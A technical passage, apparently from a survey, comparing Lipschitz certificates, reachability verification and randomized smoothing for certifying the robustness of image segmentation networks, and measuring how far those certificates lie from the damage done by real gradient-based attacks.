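A certified bound can be exact even when the attainable outputs have no volume. For example, suppose a single pixel has one input x and three classes, with a road score of 1 − x/√2, a pavement score of x/√2 and a pedestrian score that is always −5. The attainable outputs form a line in three-dimensional space, so they have no volume. The Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the margin at x = 0 is 1, which gives a certified radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Road and pavement tie at x = 1/√2, with scores of 0.5 each, so the bound is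 exact.

In the two-pixel models, too, the dimension of the set of attainable outputs does not determine whether a mask with both pixels wrong is possible. The attainable outputs form a line in a plane whether the margins move together or in opposite directions, but both pixels can be wrong at once only when the margins move together.

Many networks don't even have as many inputs as outputs. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) list the input and output sizes of the segmentation networks they tested. Three of these are listed below with two of the settings Massena and colleagues used.

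| Setting | Input values | Output scores | Scores per input value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, 1024 × 1024, 19 classes (Massena and colleagues) | 3,145,728 | 19,922,944 | 6.3 |
| Street scenes, 720 × 960, 12 classes (Hashemi and colleagues) | 2,073,600 | 8,294,400 | 4.0 |
| Chest X-rays, 512 × 512, one score per pixel (Hashemi and colleagues) | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1.0 |
| Polyp images, 256 × 256, assuming two scores per pixel (Massena and colleagues) | 196,608 | 131,072 | 0.7 |
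| Street scenes, 1024 × 2048, scores on a 256 × 512 grid (Hashemi and colleagues) | 6,291,456 | 2,490,368 | 0.4 |

Massena and colleagues say the polyp mask may not be feasible, even though the polyp images have more input values than scores. If they are right, the reason must be how the network responds to its inputs, rather than a lack of input values for the attacker to change.

### When the budget is almost spent

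Outputs near the edge of the ball are the hardest to attain. As the image moves in a straight line from X to X̃, the scores travel at most L times as far. To end at a distance of Lε from where they started, they have to move in a straight line at the full rate the whole way. To reach an output halfway to the edge, they need to average only half that rate, so they can curve or slow down along the way.

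The knapsack pushes the worst-case mask towards the rim because it keeps adding pixels until the next one doesn't fit. In the six-pixel example, flipping B and C needs 0.18 of the available budget of 0.25, so a network that stretched the right perturbation by 72% of L could flip both. With thousands of pixels, almost none of the budget is left over. Suppose the polyp mask flips 1,300 pixels and the next one weighs five times their average. The unused capacity is then less than 5/1,300 of the total, and the mask uses more than 99.8% of the budget.

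When the worst case uses nearly all of the budget, few other sets of pixels fit within it either. With ε = 0.25 in the six-pixel example, an attacker could lower accuracy to 50% by flipping B and C, B and D, B and E, C and D, or C and E. If one pair is infeasible, another may work. With ε = 0.19 the bound is still 50%, but only B and C fit within the budget, so the bound is loose if no image flips both.

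The knapsack also counts all score movement as useful to the attacker. It moves the scores of the chosen pixels by exactly the amount needed and leaves all others unchanged. A real perturbation moves scores all over the image, including those of pixels that will not flip. Suppose the network stretches the best available perturbation by a factor of 0.7L, and a fifth of the squared movement is on pixels that don't help the attacker. Since the knapsack works with squares, the usable capacity is 0.7² × 0.8, or about 39% of what the bound assumes. If the polyp pixels all have about the same weight, the attacker flips 39% as many, and the FNR rises from 0.01 to about 0.06 instead of 0.14. In this invented example, two modest inefficiencies make more than half of the certified damage unattainable.

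A larger ε makes the computed worst case harder to reach, because the scores have to keep changing at the full rate over a longer distance and one perturbation has to satisfy the conditions for more pixels at once. Massena and colleagues cite this growing infeasibility as one reason the gap between their certificates and their attacks widens as ε increases.

### Reachable sets and spurious violations

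Formal verifiers have the same problem with sets of other shapes. A reachability method passes the set of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, enclosing the result in a simpler set at each step. The final set contains every attainable output and usually many unattainable ones.

If a point in the final set gives a wrong label, the violation is real if some permitted input produces that point. It is spurious if the point is in the set only because of the simplification. The worst-case mask of a Lipschitz certificate can likewise be real or spurious.

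The shape of the set determines which spurious violations appear. The simplest set is a box, which gives each score its own interval. In the opposing two-pixel model, both margins range over [1 − ε/√2, 1 + ε/√2]. Below ε = √2 both intervals stay above zero, so the box correctly rules out any flip, whereas the Lipschitz ball allows one from ε = 1. At ε = √2 both intervals are [0, 2], and the box contains a spurious violation at the corner (0, 0), where both pixels flip.

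When the two pixels depend on separate inputs, the ball gives a tighter bound than the box. Each margin ranges over [1 − ε, 1 + ε], so the box allows both pixels to flip at ε = 1, although flipping both actually requires ε = √2. The ball is tighter because, unlike the box, it accounts for the perturbation budget that the two pixels share.

Verifiers can remove spurious violations by splitting the set of inputs and treating each part separately, which is called branch and bound. In the opposing model at ε = √2, one split at x = 0 is enough. For x between −√2 and 0, m₂ is at least 1, so the second pixel is safe, and for x between 0 and √2, m₁ is at least 1, so the first pixel is safe. Neither part allows both pixels to flip. Halving the range of each of n inputs gives 2ⁿ parts, and even a small image has thousands of inputs, so practical tools have to choose their splits carefully.

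*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of verification from image classifiers to segmentation. Massena and colleagues cite later work, including pixel-by-pixel certificates for images resembling MNIST digits and defences against attacks confined to a patch of the image. They judge that formal methods still either fail to scale to large networks on high-resolution images or give bounds too loose to be useful, and note that running time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers.

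Hashemi and colleagues hit this limit in 2025 with their group's previous method, which trained a small stand-in for the segmentation network and ran a standard reachability tool on the stand-in. The tool ran out of time or memory when they let the perturbation cover more of the image.

### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Both that earlier method and its replacement draw perturbed images at random from the permitted set, run the network on them and build an output set that contains nearly all the results, so neither gives a guarantee for every perturbation. In the replacement, Hashemi and colleagues use the sampled outputs directly instead of the trained stand-in.

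The method starts with about 4,000 sampled outputs, compresses them to their main directions of variation and forms the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. It then takes about 8,000 more samples and measures how far each output lies from the nearest point in the hull. It widens the hull enough to cover all but the largest of these distances.

The method guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, a coverage of 99.9%, meaning that at least 99.9% of random perturbations give an output inside the set. If the finished set missed more than one perturbation in a thousand, we would expect at least eight misses among 8,000 samples. The method leaves only one sample outside, and the probability of seeing one or none when eight are expected is about 0.3%, which gives the 99.7% confidence.

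The hull is built from sampled network outputs, so it can capture dependencies between pixels. In the opposing two-pixel model, every sample satisfies m₁ + m₂ = 2, so the hull is a segment of that line and excludes (0, 0). But the method's last step discards this information by reducing the hull to one interval per score and checking each pixel separately. A pixel counts as robust if the interval of its original label lies above all the others, and as unknown if the intervals overlap.

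The method covers random perturbations but not ones chosen by an attacker. In the experiments that compare it with smoothing, Hashemi and colleagues draw perturbations uniformly from the ball. A random direction in 196,608 dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular damaging direction. All but about one in a thousand such perturbations move less than 0.7% of their length in that direction. An attacker who knows the direction can put the whole perturbation into it and move over 140 times as far. Brau and colleagues note more generally that adversarial perturbations take little compute to find but are "rarely encountered by chance".

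In the published comparison on 200 street scenes, a simpler, box-based version of the method left 0.064% of pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17, while an established smoothing method abstained on 7%. At a radius of 0.82, the figures were 0.076% and 39%. The first method's uncertified share hardly changes although the radius grows almost fivefold, as one would expect if random perturbations of either size seldom matter. The smoothing guarantee covers every image in the ball, but it applies to the smoothed model. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ and suggest a variant of their method for worst-case distributions, but leave it to future work.

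This kind of guarantee proves very little against an attacker, but it may be the more relevant one for sensor noise or other disturbances that nobody chooses, provided the assumed distribution resembles the real one.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead give a guarantee that covers every perturbation in the ball but has some probability of failing on an image. They tested it on image and text classifiers, not on segmentation. They replace a slow certificate with a fast proxy, such as a rule that approves a prediction if its score after one draw of random noise exceeds a threshold. They run the slow certificate only on a calibration set of 200 to 500 images, then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an image that the slow certificate rejected.

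The promise is that, on average over future images, the proxy approves a prediction that the attacker has flipped at most 5% of the time. Since the attacker may already have altered the image, the calibration has to aim for less than 5%. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ, it aims for

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the radius. With σ = 0.5 this gives about 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at a radius of 0.5. At 0.75 it is below 0.1%, which a calibration set of 500 images is too small to establish.

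On ImageNet photographs, randomised smoothing certified 70% of predictions at a radius of 0.14, and the proxy approved 56%. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 55% and 29%. Used alone, the proxy is mostly more conservative than the certificate it replaces, but it is faster because its certification step takes one run of the network instead of 1,950. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used smoothing as a fallback for images that the proxy rejected, the approved share at 0.14 rose to 72%. The two points above smoothing's 70% are predictions that only the proxy approved, so they have no sound certificate.

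The 5% limit is an average over calibration sets as well as images, so the rate for a single calibration can exceed it, as in one test that measured 5.8%. The limit also depends on future clean images resembling those in the calibration set, and it doesn't apply to individual images or classes separately. A type of image that made up 4% of the total could receive a false approval every time without breaking the limit.

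## Certifying pixels one by one or all together

Randomised smoothing works with any segmentation network, because it needs only the masks that the network produces, not a limit on how fast the scores can change. It gives each pixel a separate guarantee, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores of all pixels can change together. Combining the separate guarantees into one figure for the whole mask can make the bound looser, even if the guarantee for each pixel is tight.

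### A vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the version of randomized smoothing that later work builds on, for classifiers that give one label to an image. The method makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each copy and takes the class with the most votes. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. An attacker who moves the image a short distance moves the distribution of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote shares can't change much.

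If the winning class has a share p of the votes over all possible noise, no perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 75%, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674 and R is 0.34. With a share of 50%, R is zero. More noise increases the radius for a given share, but it also makes the copies harder to read, which tends to lower both the share and the accuracy.

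To certify a segmentation network, each pixel's class is decided by a separate vote over noisy copies of the image, and in a street scene many of these votes are close. Along the edge between road and pavement, for example, the winning class may have 51%. Proving that such a class has a majority, at the level of certainty a large image requires, takes roughly 90,000 noisy copies.

SegCertify, the method in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), abstains on these pixels and leaves them unlabelled. It fixes a threshold τ in advance and labels a pixel only if the winning class's share of the votes is above τ. Every labelled pixel then has the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.34 whether the winning class has 76% of the votes or 99.9%, although a share of 99.9% would justify 1.55. Hashemi and colleagues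 therefore describe the fixed threshold as a more conservative definition of smoothing.

The guarantee covers the winning class but not its share of the votes. On an attacked image just inside the radius, road still wins, but its share may have dropped from 76% to a little over 50%. If SegCertify runs on that image, it may abstain, so an attacker who cannot change road to pavement might still be able to remove the road label.

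### A million tests on one image

SegCertify estimates the vote shares from a sample because it is impossible to count votes over all possible noise. It uses a small batch of noisy copies to pick a candidate class for each pixel, then counts the votes for that class in a fresh batch. It then computes a p-value, the probability of getting at least that many votes if the true share were only τ. If the p-value is small enough, the pixel is labeled with the candidate class.

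An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels needs 1,048,576 of these tests. With an error rate of 0.1% per test, up to about a thousand pixels could get a false certificate. SegCertify instead limits the probability of even one false certificate in the image to at most α. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of pixels. For α = 0.001, each pixel then needs a p-value below about 10⁻⁹.

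Holm's procedure, which SegCertify uses, is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, the threshold is ten times its initial value.

At τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, certifying a single pixel takes 25 noisy copies with unanimous votes, and certifying each pixel in a million-pixel image takes 73. The number of copies grows much more slowly than the number of tests because the p-value of a unanimous vote among n copies is τⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n increases.

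With 100 votes per pixel, the Bonferroni rule requires 98 for the winning class, so three dissenting votes are enough to leave a pixel blank. A pixel with a true share of 90% is well above the 75% threshold, but it would almost never get 98 votes, so SegCertify would almost always leave it blank. With 1,000 votes, about 830 are enough, and the same pixel passes easily.

A blank pixel can therefore mean that the true share is too low, or that the sample is too small to prove that the share is high enough. More samples help only in the second case. Neither case involves finding a perturbation that changes the pixel's label.

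### The worst model with the same votes

Unlimited sampling would not remove all the pessimism. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius R is tight if the vote shares are all we know about the base classifier. No larger radius is valid in that case, because for any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with exactly those shares whose smoothed answer changes. This worst-case classifier is linear, with a decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation.

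To illustrate the restriction, suppose a pixel's label depends on one input value, x, and σ is 0.5. The base classifier labels the pixel "road" as long as x is less than 0.34 above its clean value, and "pavement" beyond that. It therefore labels 75% of the noisy copies "road". If the attacker raises x by 0.34, the image lies on the boundary and the vote is tied, so the certificate is exact.

Now suppose the base classifier cuts the range of x into strips 0.01 wide and outputs "pavement" in the last quarter of each strip and "road" in the rest. The noise spreads the copies over a hundred or more strips, so road gets 75% of the votes wherever the attacker moves x, and no perturbation changes the smoothed label. The certified radius is still 0.34, because the vote shares are the same as before.

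A trained network is neither of these, and we can't tell from its vote shares which one it resembles more. When SegCertify fails to certify a pixel at some budget, a model with these vote shares could be vulnerable there, but the trained network may not be.

Some of the slack is easy to remove. With three or more classes, the simplest procedure assumes that all votes not cast for the winner went to a single rival, and *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) points out that this can be loose. It estimates the runner-up's share, p_B, separately from the winner's share, p_A, and uses both:

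R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If road has 75% of the votes, pavement 15% and pedestrian 10%, then at σ = 0.5 the radius increases from 0.34 to 0.43.

### One image, or one for every pixel

SegCertify's certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pixels that are correct and have a radius of at least ε. Each pixel passes or fails on its own, so the failing pixels need not all fail on the same attacked image.

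The six-pixel example from the Lipschitz calculation shows how much lower the certified accuracy can be when pixels are counted separately. The budget was 0.25. Pixel A was wrong from the start, so its radius was 0, and pixels B to F had radii of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50. Only F has a radius above 0.25, so the separate count certifies one pixel, an accuracy of 1/6 (17%). The knapsack calculation certified three pixels, or 50%.

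Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, separate the two kinds of pessimism with a pair of inequalities. Let Hₙ be the set of images on which pixel n provably keeps its label, and let X̃ range over the images within the budget. Then

min over X̃ of (number of pixels that keep their label at X̃)

≥ min over X̃ of (number of pixels with X̃ in Hₙ)

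≥ number of pixels whose Hₙ contains every permitted X̃

The top line is the true worst case for stability, the number of labels that survive the most damaging single image. The middle line replaces the model's behaviour with what the per-pixel certificates can prove, so the worst-model argument loosens the bound at this step. The bottom line, which SegCertify computes, moves the minimum inside the count, which allows the attacker a different image for every pixel.

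Computing the middle line instead gains nothing for SegCertify, because its certified sets are all ℓ2 balls around the same clean image. Any image at distance 0.25 lies outside every ball with a smaller radius, whichever direction the attacker chooses. In the six-pixel example, it lies outside all five balls of A to E, so the middle line is one pixel, the same as the bottom line.

Storing each certified set as a ball loses the direction of the attack. In the earlier model with one input x and two pixels whose margins move in opposite directions, no value of x flips both pixels. If the certified sets record which direction flips which pixel, then at a budget of √2 the middle line is one safe pixel and the bottom line is zero. Storing each set as the ball |x| < √2 makes both lines zero.

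The knapsack gets three pixels from the same six radii because it also uses the fact that L limits the movement of all the scores together. Vote shares imply no such limit. The base classifier could have a flat boundary for each pixel, with all the boundaries parallel but at different distances. A single push perpendicular to these boundaries would then flip every pixel with a radius below 0.25, and the separate count would be exact. To do better, a certificate needs some information about which parts of the image each pixel's prediction depends on.

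### Receptive fields

Changes outside a pixel's receptive field cannot affect the pixel's label. To flip two pixels whose receptive fields don't overlap, an attacker therefore has to use part of the budget in each field.

Suppose the radii in the six-pixel example come from smoothing, and consider three ways the pixels might depend on the image:

| What the pixels depend on | Most pixels wrong at ε = 0.25 | Pixels safe |
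|---|---|---|
| All on the whole image | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |
| A to D on the left half, E and F on the right half | A, B, C, D | 2 |
| Each on a region of its own | A, B, C | 3 |

In the middle row, flipping D takes a squared change of 0.04 in the left half, and the same change may also flip B and C. That leaves 0.0225 of the squared budget of 0.0625, which is too little to flip E in the right half. In the last row, the squared radii add up as they do in the knapsack, and the result is the same.

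*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; originally published in 2021) turned this idea into the first collective certificate and applied it to graphs, not images. One of the test sets, Citeseer, contains 2,110 documents joined by 3,668 citation links, and the network assigns each document to one of six classes. An attacker may delete a limited number of document features across the whole graph. Each prediction depends only on documents at most two links away, so the attacker has to spread the deletions to change predictions all over the graph.

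The separate and collective counts used the same network and the same smoothing certificate for each document, and differed only in how they combined the certificates. The average certifiable budget rose from 7 deletions with the separate count to 351 with the collective one. This average weights each budget by the share of predictions still certified at that budget, so it does not mean that the whole graph is safe against 351 deletions. The gain also depends heavily on the data. Even 351 deletions amount to only one for every six documents, and small neighbourhoods make it hard for one deletion to affect many predictions.

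Image networks are less suited to collective certification, and DeepLabV3 is designed to have wide receptive fields. If every pixel's receptive field covers the whole image, the collective certificate gives the same result as counting the pixels certified one by one.

### Uneven noise and one shared budget

In many networks, any pixel in the image can affect a pixel's label, but nearby pixels usually matter most. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues call such models softly local, and their method, localised smoothing, is meant to exploit this. It divides the image into a grid. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds little noise to that cell and more noise to cells further away. The light noise preserves the detail that matters most, and the heavy noise elsewhere gives strong protection against distant changes.

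Each cell has its own noise pattern, so the certified sets are no longer balls. If s_d is the standard deviation of the noise on input value d, and q is the share of votes for the winning class, the label is safe as long as

Σ (x̃_d − x_d)² / s_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²

A change to a very noisy value adds little to this sum. Suppose an image has two halves with one pixel in each, and the noise is 0.15 on a pixel's own half and 1.0 on the other half. If both pixels have a vote share of 90%, the right-hand side is 1.64. An attacker can exceed this with a change of 0.19 when working only in a pixel's own half, but needs a change of 1.28 when working only in the other half.

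Flipping both pixels takes a change of 0.19 in each half, or 0.27 in total. At budgets between 0.19 and 0.27, the separate count certifies neither pixel because either could flip on its own. The collective count certifies one because no single image within the budget can exceed both limits.

With thousands of pixels, finding the attacker's best division of the budget becomes an optimisation problem. Let b_d be the squared change to input value d, let w_nd be 1/s_d² for the noise used to label pixel n, and let ηₙ be that pixel's (Φ⁻¹(q))². The variable tₙ is 1 if pixel n remains certified and 0 if it does not. The certificate is the smallest value of

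Σ tₙ

subject to two conditions:

Σ_d w_nd · b_d ≥ (1 − tₙ) · ηₙ for every pixel n

Σ_d b_d ≤ ε²

Under the condition on each pixel, the attacker can set tₙ to 0 only by using enough of the budget in the places that pixel n depends on. The other condition makes all pixels share the same budget.

If every tₙ has to be exactly 0 or 1, large problems take too long to solve. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore also allow values in between, which turns the task into a linear program that computers can solve quickly. This gives the attacker more choices, so the minimum cannot rise and the bound stays valid. The researchers also shrink the problem by treating all the input values in a grid cell as one variable and grouping pixels with similar values of ηₙ.

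They tested the method on 100 half-size photographs from Pascal-VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes, using a U-Net segmentation network and a grid of 3 by 5 cells. The noise ranged from 0.15 in a pixel's own cell to 1.0 far away. When they counted the pixels separately, the method certified nothing at budgets above 0.45. With the linear program, it still certified some pixels at budgets up to 1.15. The network and the votes were the same in both cases, so the entire difference came from the looser bound that separate counting gives.

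In one experiment, Schuchardt and colleagues compared their localised smoothing with SegCertify, using 10,240 samples per output pixel for each method. Localised smoothing needed a separate set of noisy images for each of its fifteen noise patterns, so it used 153,600 images, while SegCertify used 10,240. Localised smoothing offered the better combination of accuracy and robustness for all models with a mean IoU above 35.3%. For example, it beat a SegCertify model with a mean IoU of 46.3% by 6.1 points, with a slightly larger average certified radius. This comparison doesn't show that localised smoothing is the better method, because it used fifteen times as many images.

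When they also gave SegCertify 153,600 images, it did better over most of the range. Localised smoothing kept its advantage only for models with a mean IoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. They conclude that U-Net is local enough to benefit from the method, but not enough to make up for the smaller number of samples per cell. A tighter way of combining certificates can therefore do worse than a cruder one that has more samples per cell.

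### Smoothing against the Lipschitz bound on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared SegCertify with their Lipschitz bound on Cityscapes. For SegCertify, they trained an unconstrained DeepLabV3 on noisy images, tried six noise levels and kept the best one for each number of passes through the network. They set α to 0.001 and counted blank pixels as errors because a downstream system can't use them.

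| Budget ε | Method | Noise σ | Passes per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | none | 1 | 81.80% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 0.3 | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 0.2 | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | none | 1 | 77.34% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 0.4 | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 0.2 | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

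At a budget of 0.17, SegCertify's certified accuracy goes from 38.91% to 84.84% when the noise level and the number of votes change. The attacker's norm and budget are the same in both rows.

The pixel tests probably explain most of this jump. To reach a radius of 0.17 with σ = 0.2, the winning class needs a share above 80%. If all 60 passes count as votes, even a unanimous result has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, far above the 10⁻⁹ that an image of this size requires, so SegCertify could not label any pixel. With σ = 0.4, the required share drops to 66% and a unanimous vote passes, but the network has to segment much noisier images. Massena and colleagues tried six noise levels and ended up with 0.4, the lowest at which 60 votes can certify anything at this radius. With 120 votes, σ = 0.2 becomes usable.

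SegCertify also scores higher at the larger budget of 0.17 (84.84%) than at 0.1 (83.13%), but only because the first figure comes from 120 votes and the second from 80. The gap cannot reflect the model's robustness, since any pixel that is safe at 0.17 is also safe at 0.1. If both rows used the same network, the 84.84% therefore holds at 0.1 as well.

Massena and colleagues report that their method is about 600 times faster than SegCertify. Most of that gap may come from computing p-values rather than running the network. Doubling the passes through the network from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so most of each minute presumably went into the p-values. Massena and colleagues say this step takes a lot of computation, and more for larger images. But a p-value depends only on the vote count, and with 120 votes there are only 121 possible counts, so a program could compute the p-values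 once and look them up. SegCertify would still be much slower, since 120 passes take several seconds and the Lipschitz certificate takes 0.1 seconds.

The two methods certify different models, so a higher certified accuracy for SegCertify doesn't mean that its bound is tighter. Its unconstrained network may label more pixels correctly to begin with. The test on cat and dog photographs removes this difference by using the same network for both methods. There, smoothing needed at least 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz bound and took about 2,000 times as long.

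Those images had only 128 by 128 pixels, and α was 0.01, so the test for each pixel was much easier than on Cityscapes. Smoothing still needed about ten times as many samples to get ahead, probably because the base network used on Cityscapes was more accurate, although differences between the datasets could also explain it.

The Lipschitz figures benefit from counting pixels jointly, unlike the SegCertify figures. A SegCertify lower bound of 84.84% would hold even against an attacker who could use a different image for every pixel, so the smoothed model may do better against a real attacker, who must use one image for all of them. Massena and colleagues left localised smoothing out of the comparison because of its running time, which its inventors had reported as 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image.

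### More votes per pass, and cheaper votes

Later smoothing research has mostly tried to increase the share of votes for the right class or reduce the number of passes through the network. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before the segmentation network labels it. The cleaned copies resemble the network's ordinary inputs, so its labels agree across more of them. This improved on SegCertify's certified results on Cityscapes and Pascal-Context, another set of labelled scenes, but every copy must also pass through the diffusion model.

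*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstention by giving a less specific answer. If the votes at a pixel are split between two similar classes, neither may reach the threshold, but a broader class that includes both may, and the method then certifies that class. For a driving system, a proof that a pixel shows some kind of vehicle is more useful than no answer, though the certificate no longer rules out confusion between a car and a lorry.

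In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce the number of passes by replacing most of the sampling in image space with a calculation on the network's class probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, and without training on noisy images. These results are for classification, with one label per image. The method has yet to be tried on a street scene, which requires a million simultaneous tests.

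Massena and colleagues concede that it is hard for Lipschitz networks to match the best smoothed segmentation models when those models can use many samples or a diffusion model.

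## Measuring the gap with attacks

Researchers judge how loose a certificate is by attacking the same network and comparing the result with the certified bound. If the two are close, both must be near the true worst case. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because the bound may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both.

### The worst result for each image

The usual procedure is to run several attacks on every image, keep the lowest score for each image and average those scores. Suppose one attack leaves 60% of the pixels correct on one image and 90% on another, while a different attack leaves 90% and 50%. The attacks average 75% and 70% respectively. Keeping the lowest score for each image gives 60% and 50%, an average of 55%. Combining attacks this way is valid because the true worst case is also a minimum taken separately for each image.

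If an attack figure falls below the certified bound in a like-for-like comparison, there is a mistake in the proof, the software or the attack. Running attacks is therefore also an easy way to test whether a certificate is sound in practice.

### What a segmentation attack optimises

*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) uses two kinds of attack. One searches for the perturbation that causes the most error within a fixed budget. The other searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a given error, such as 90% of pixels wrong.

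Attacks cannot directly maximize the number of wrong pixels by following its gradient, because that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. They instead increase a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss averaged over the pixels. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, the attacker calculates how the loss changes with each input value and moves the image a small step in the direction that increases it. If the image has left the ball of allowed images, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside. The attacker repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps.

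The substitute can mislead. With two classes, the force with which an attack on the cross-entropy pushes down a pixel's margin m is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

The loss gradient is 0.05 for a pixel that is still right with a margin of 3, and 0.95 for one that is already wrong with a margin of −3. A plain attack therefore gives about twenty times as much weight to the pixel that is already wrong as to the one it still has to flip. This hardly matters for a classifier, where the attack ends as soon as the single label changes. Segmentation attacks often reweight the pixels or ignore those that are already wrong, although an ignored pixel can return to its correct label.

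Gradient attacks can also fail when a change that brings one pixel closer to flipping makes another safer. In the earlier model with one input x and margins of 1 + x/√2 and 1 − x/√2, raising x has this effect, making the first pixel safer and the second easier to flip. At the clean input, x = 0, the two effects on the loss cancel exactly, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves and reports 100% accuracy at every budget. At a budget of √2, the true worst case is 50% and the certified bound is 0%, so the attack slack and the certificate slack are 50 points each. If the attack starts from any other x, the effects no longer cancel and it finds the flip. Real networks are not this symmetrical, but the example shows why evaluators try several starting points and losses.

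Gradient-free attacks have worked on classifiers, but *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) reports that attempts to adapt them to segmentation have had serious difficulties, partly because the output has so many dimensions. Most evaluations therefore use only gradient attacks, and whatever makes one of these fail may make the others fail too.

### The experiment on pet photographs

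Massena and colleagues measured the gap on Oxford-IIIT Pet, the cat and dog photographs they also used to compare their bound with smoothing. They attacked 500 images at a range of ℓ2 budgets ε with three published attacks, ALMA, ASMA and PDPGD. For each image they kept the most damaging result, and they plotted the remaining pixel accuracy next to the certified accuracy. The gap widens as ε grows. They published the curves without a table of values, so the experiment is better evidence that the gap widens than of its exact size.

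They offer three explanations, which concern different things:

| Explanation | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| The Lipschitz bound is tight at small budgets, and robustness at larger ones requires a more robust but less accurate network | The certificate and the model |
| The score changes that the bound allows become less feasible as ε grows | The certificate |
| An attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, which may be too optimistic | The attack |

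The claim that the bound is tight at small budgets needs some care, because any certificate of this kind will show a small gap when the budget is small enough. At ε = 0 the ball contains only the clean image, so the certified bound and the accuracy under attack both equal the clean accuracy. If Massena and colleagues had used an L three times too large, their curves would still have started at the same point but separated sooner. The gap also has to close again eventually, because an attacker with a budget large enough to replace the whole picture could ruin almost any mask. The useful measure is how quickly the gap opens at budgets that matter.

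The model's margins explain the budget at which the gap opens. If most of a network's margins are thin, its certified accuracy drops sharply at a small budget, even if attacks at that budget do little damage. Training for wider margins moves the drop to a larger budget, but it doesn't make the worst-case mask easier to attain, so certificate slack may remain.

The growing infeasibility of the score changes is certificate slack, and the optimism of the attacks is attack slack. Both could produce the same widening curves, and the experiment cannot tell them apart. Massena and colleagues also conclude from the attacked accuracy that their networks are "very robust to adversarial perturbations". That conclusion rests entirely on the strength of three attacks. (Their references for the three are out of order, and one of them leads to an attack usually called DAG, so anyone repeating the test should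 check the code to see what ran.)

### Robust models that failed under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) study how far off an attack figure can be. They ran ten attacks on each of 22 models that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and kept the worst result for each image. The attacks could change every input value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. This is an ℓ∞-norm budget, which limits the largest single change, not the total.

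Every model trained on an even mix of clean and attacked images failed, including the published models from a defence called DDC-AT. On Cityscapes, one DDC-AT model labelled 92.80% of pixels correctly on clean images and 0.01% under attack. Halmosi and Jelasity had already concluded in 2023 that a DDC-AT model only obfuscated its gradients. The gradients of such a model give an attack no useful direction, so weak attacks fail even though small changes to an image can still make the model mislabel it.

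Models trained only on attacked images did better, and the best of them looked robust by pixel accuracy. The results for one of these, SEA-AT-Tiny, on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.75% | 71.84% |
| Pixel accuracy without the background | 86.39% | 52.99% |
| Mean IoU, pooled over all images | 72.09% | 32.79% |
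| Mean IoU, averaged image by image | 74.07% | 13.20% |

Background makes up 74% of the pixels in this dataset. A model that labelled everything background would therefore score about 74% on pixel accuracy, slightly more than SEA-AT-Tiny scores under attack.

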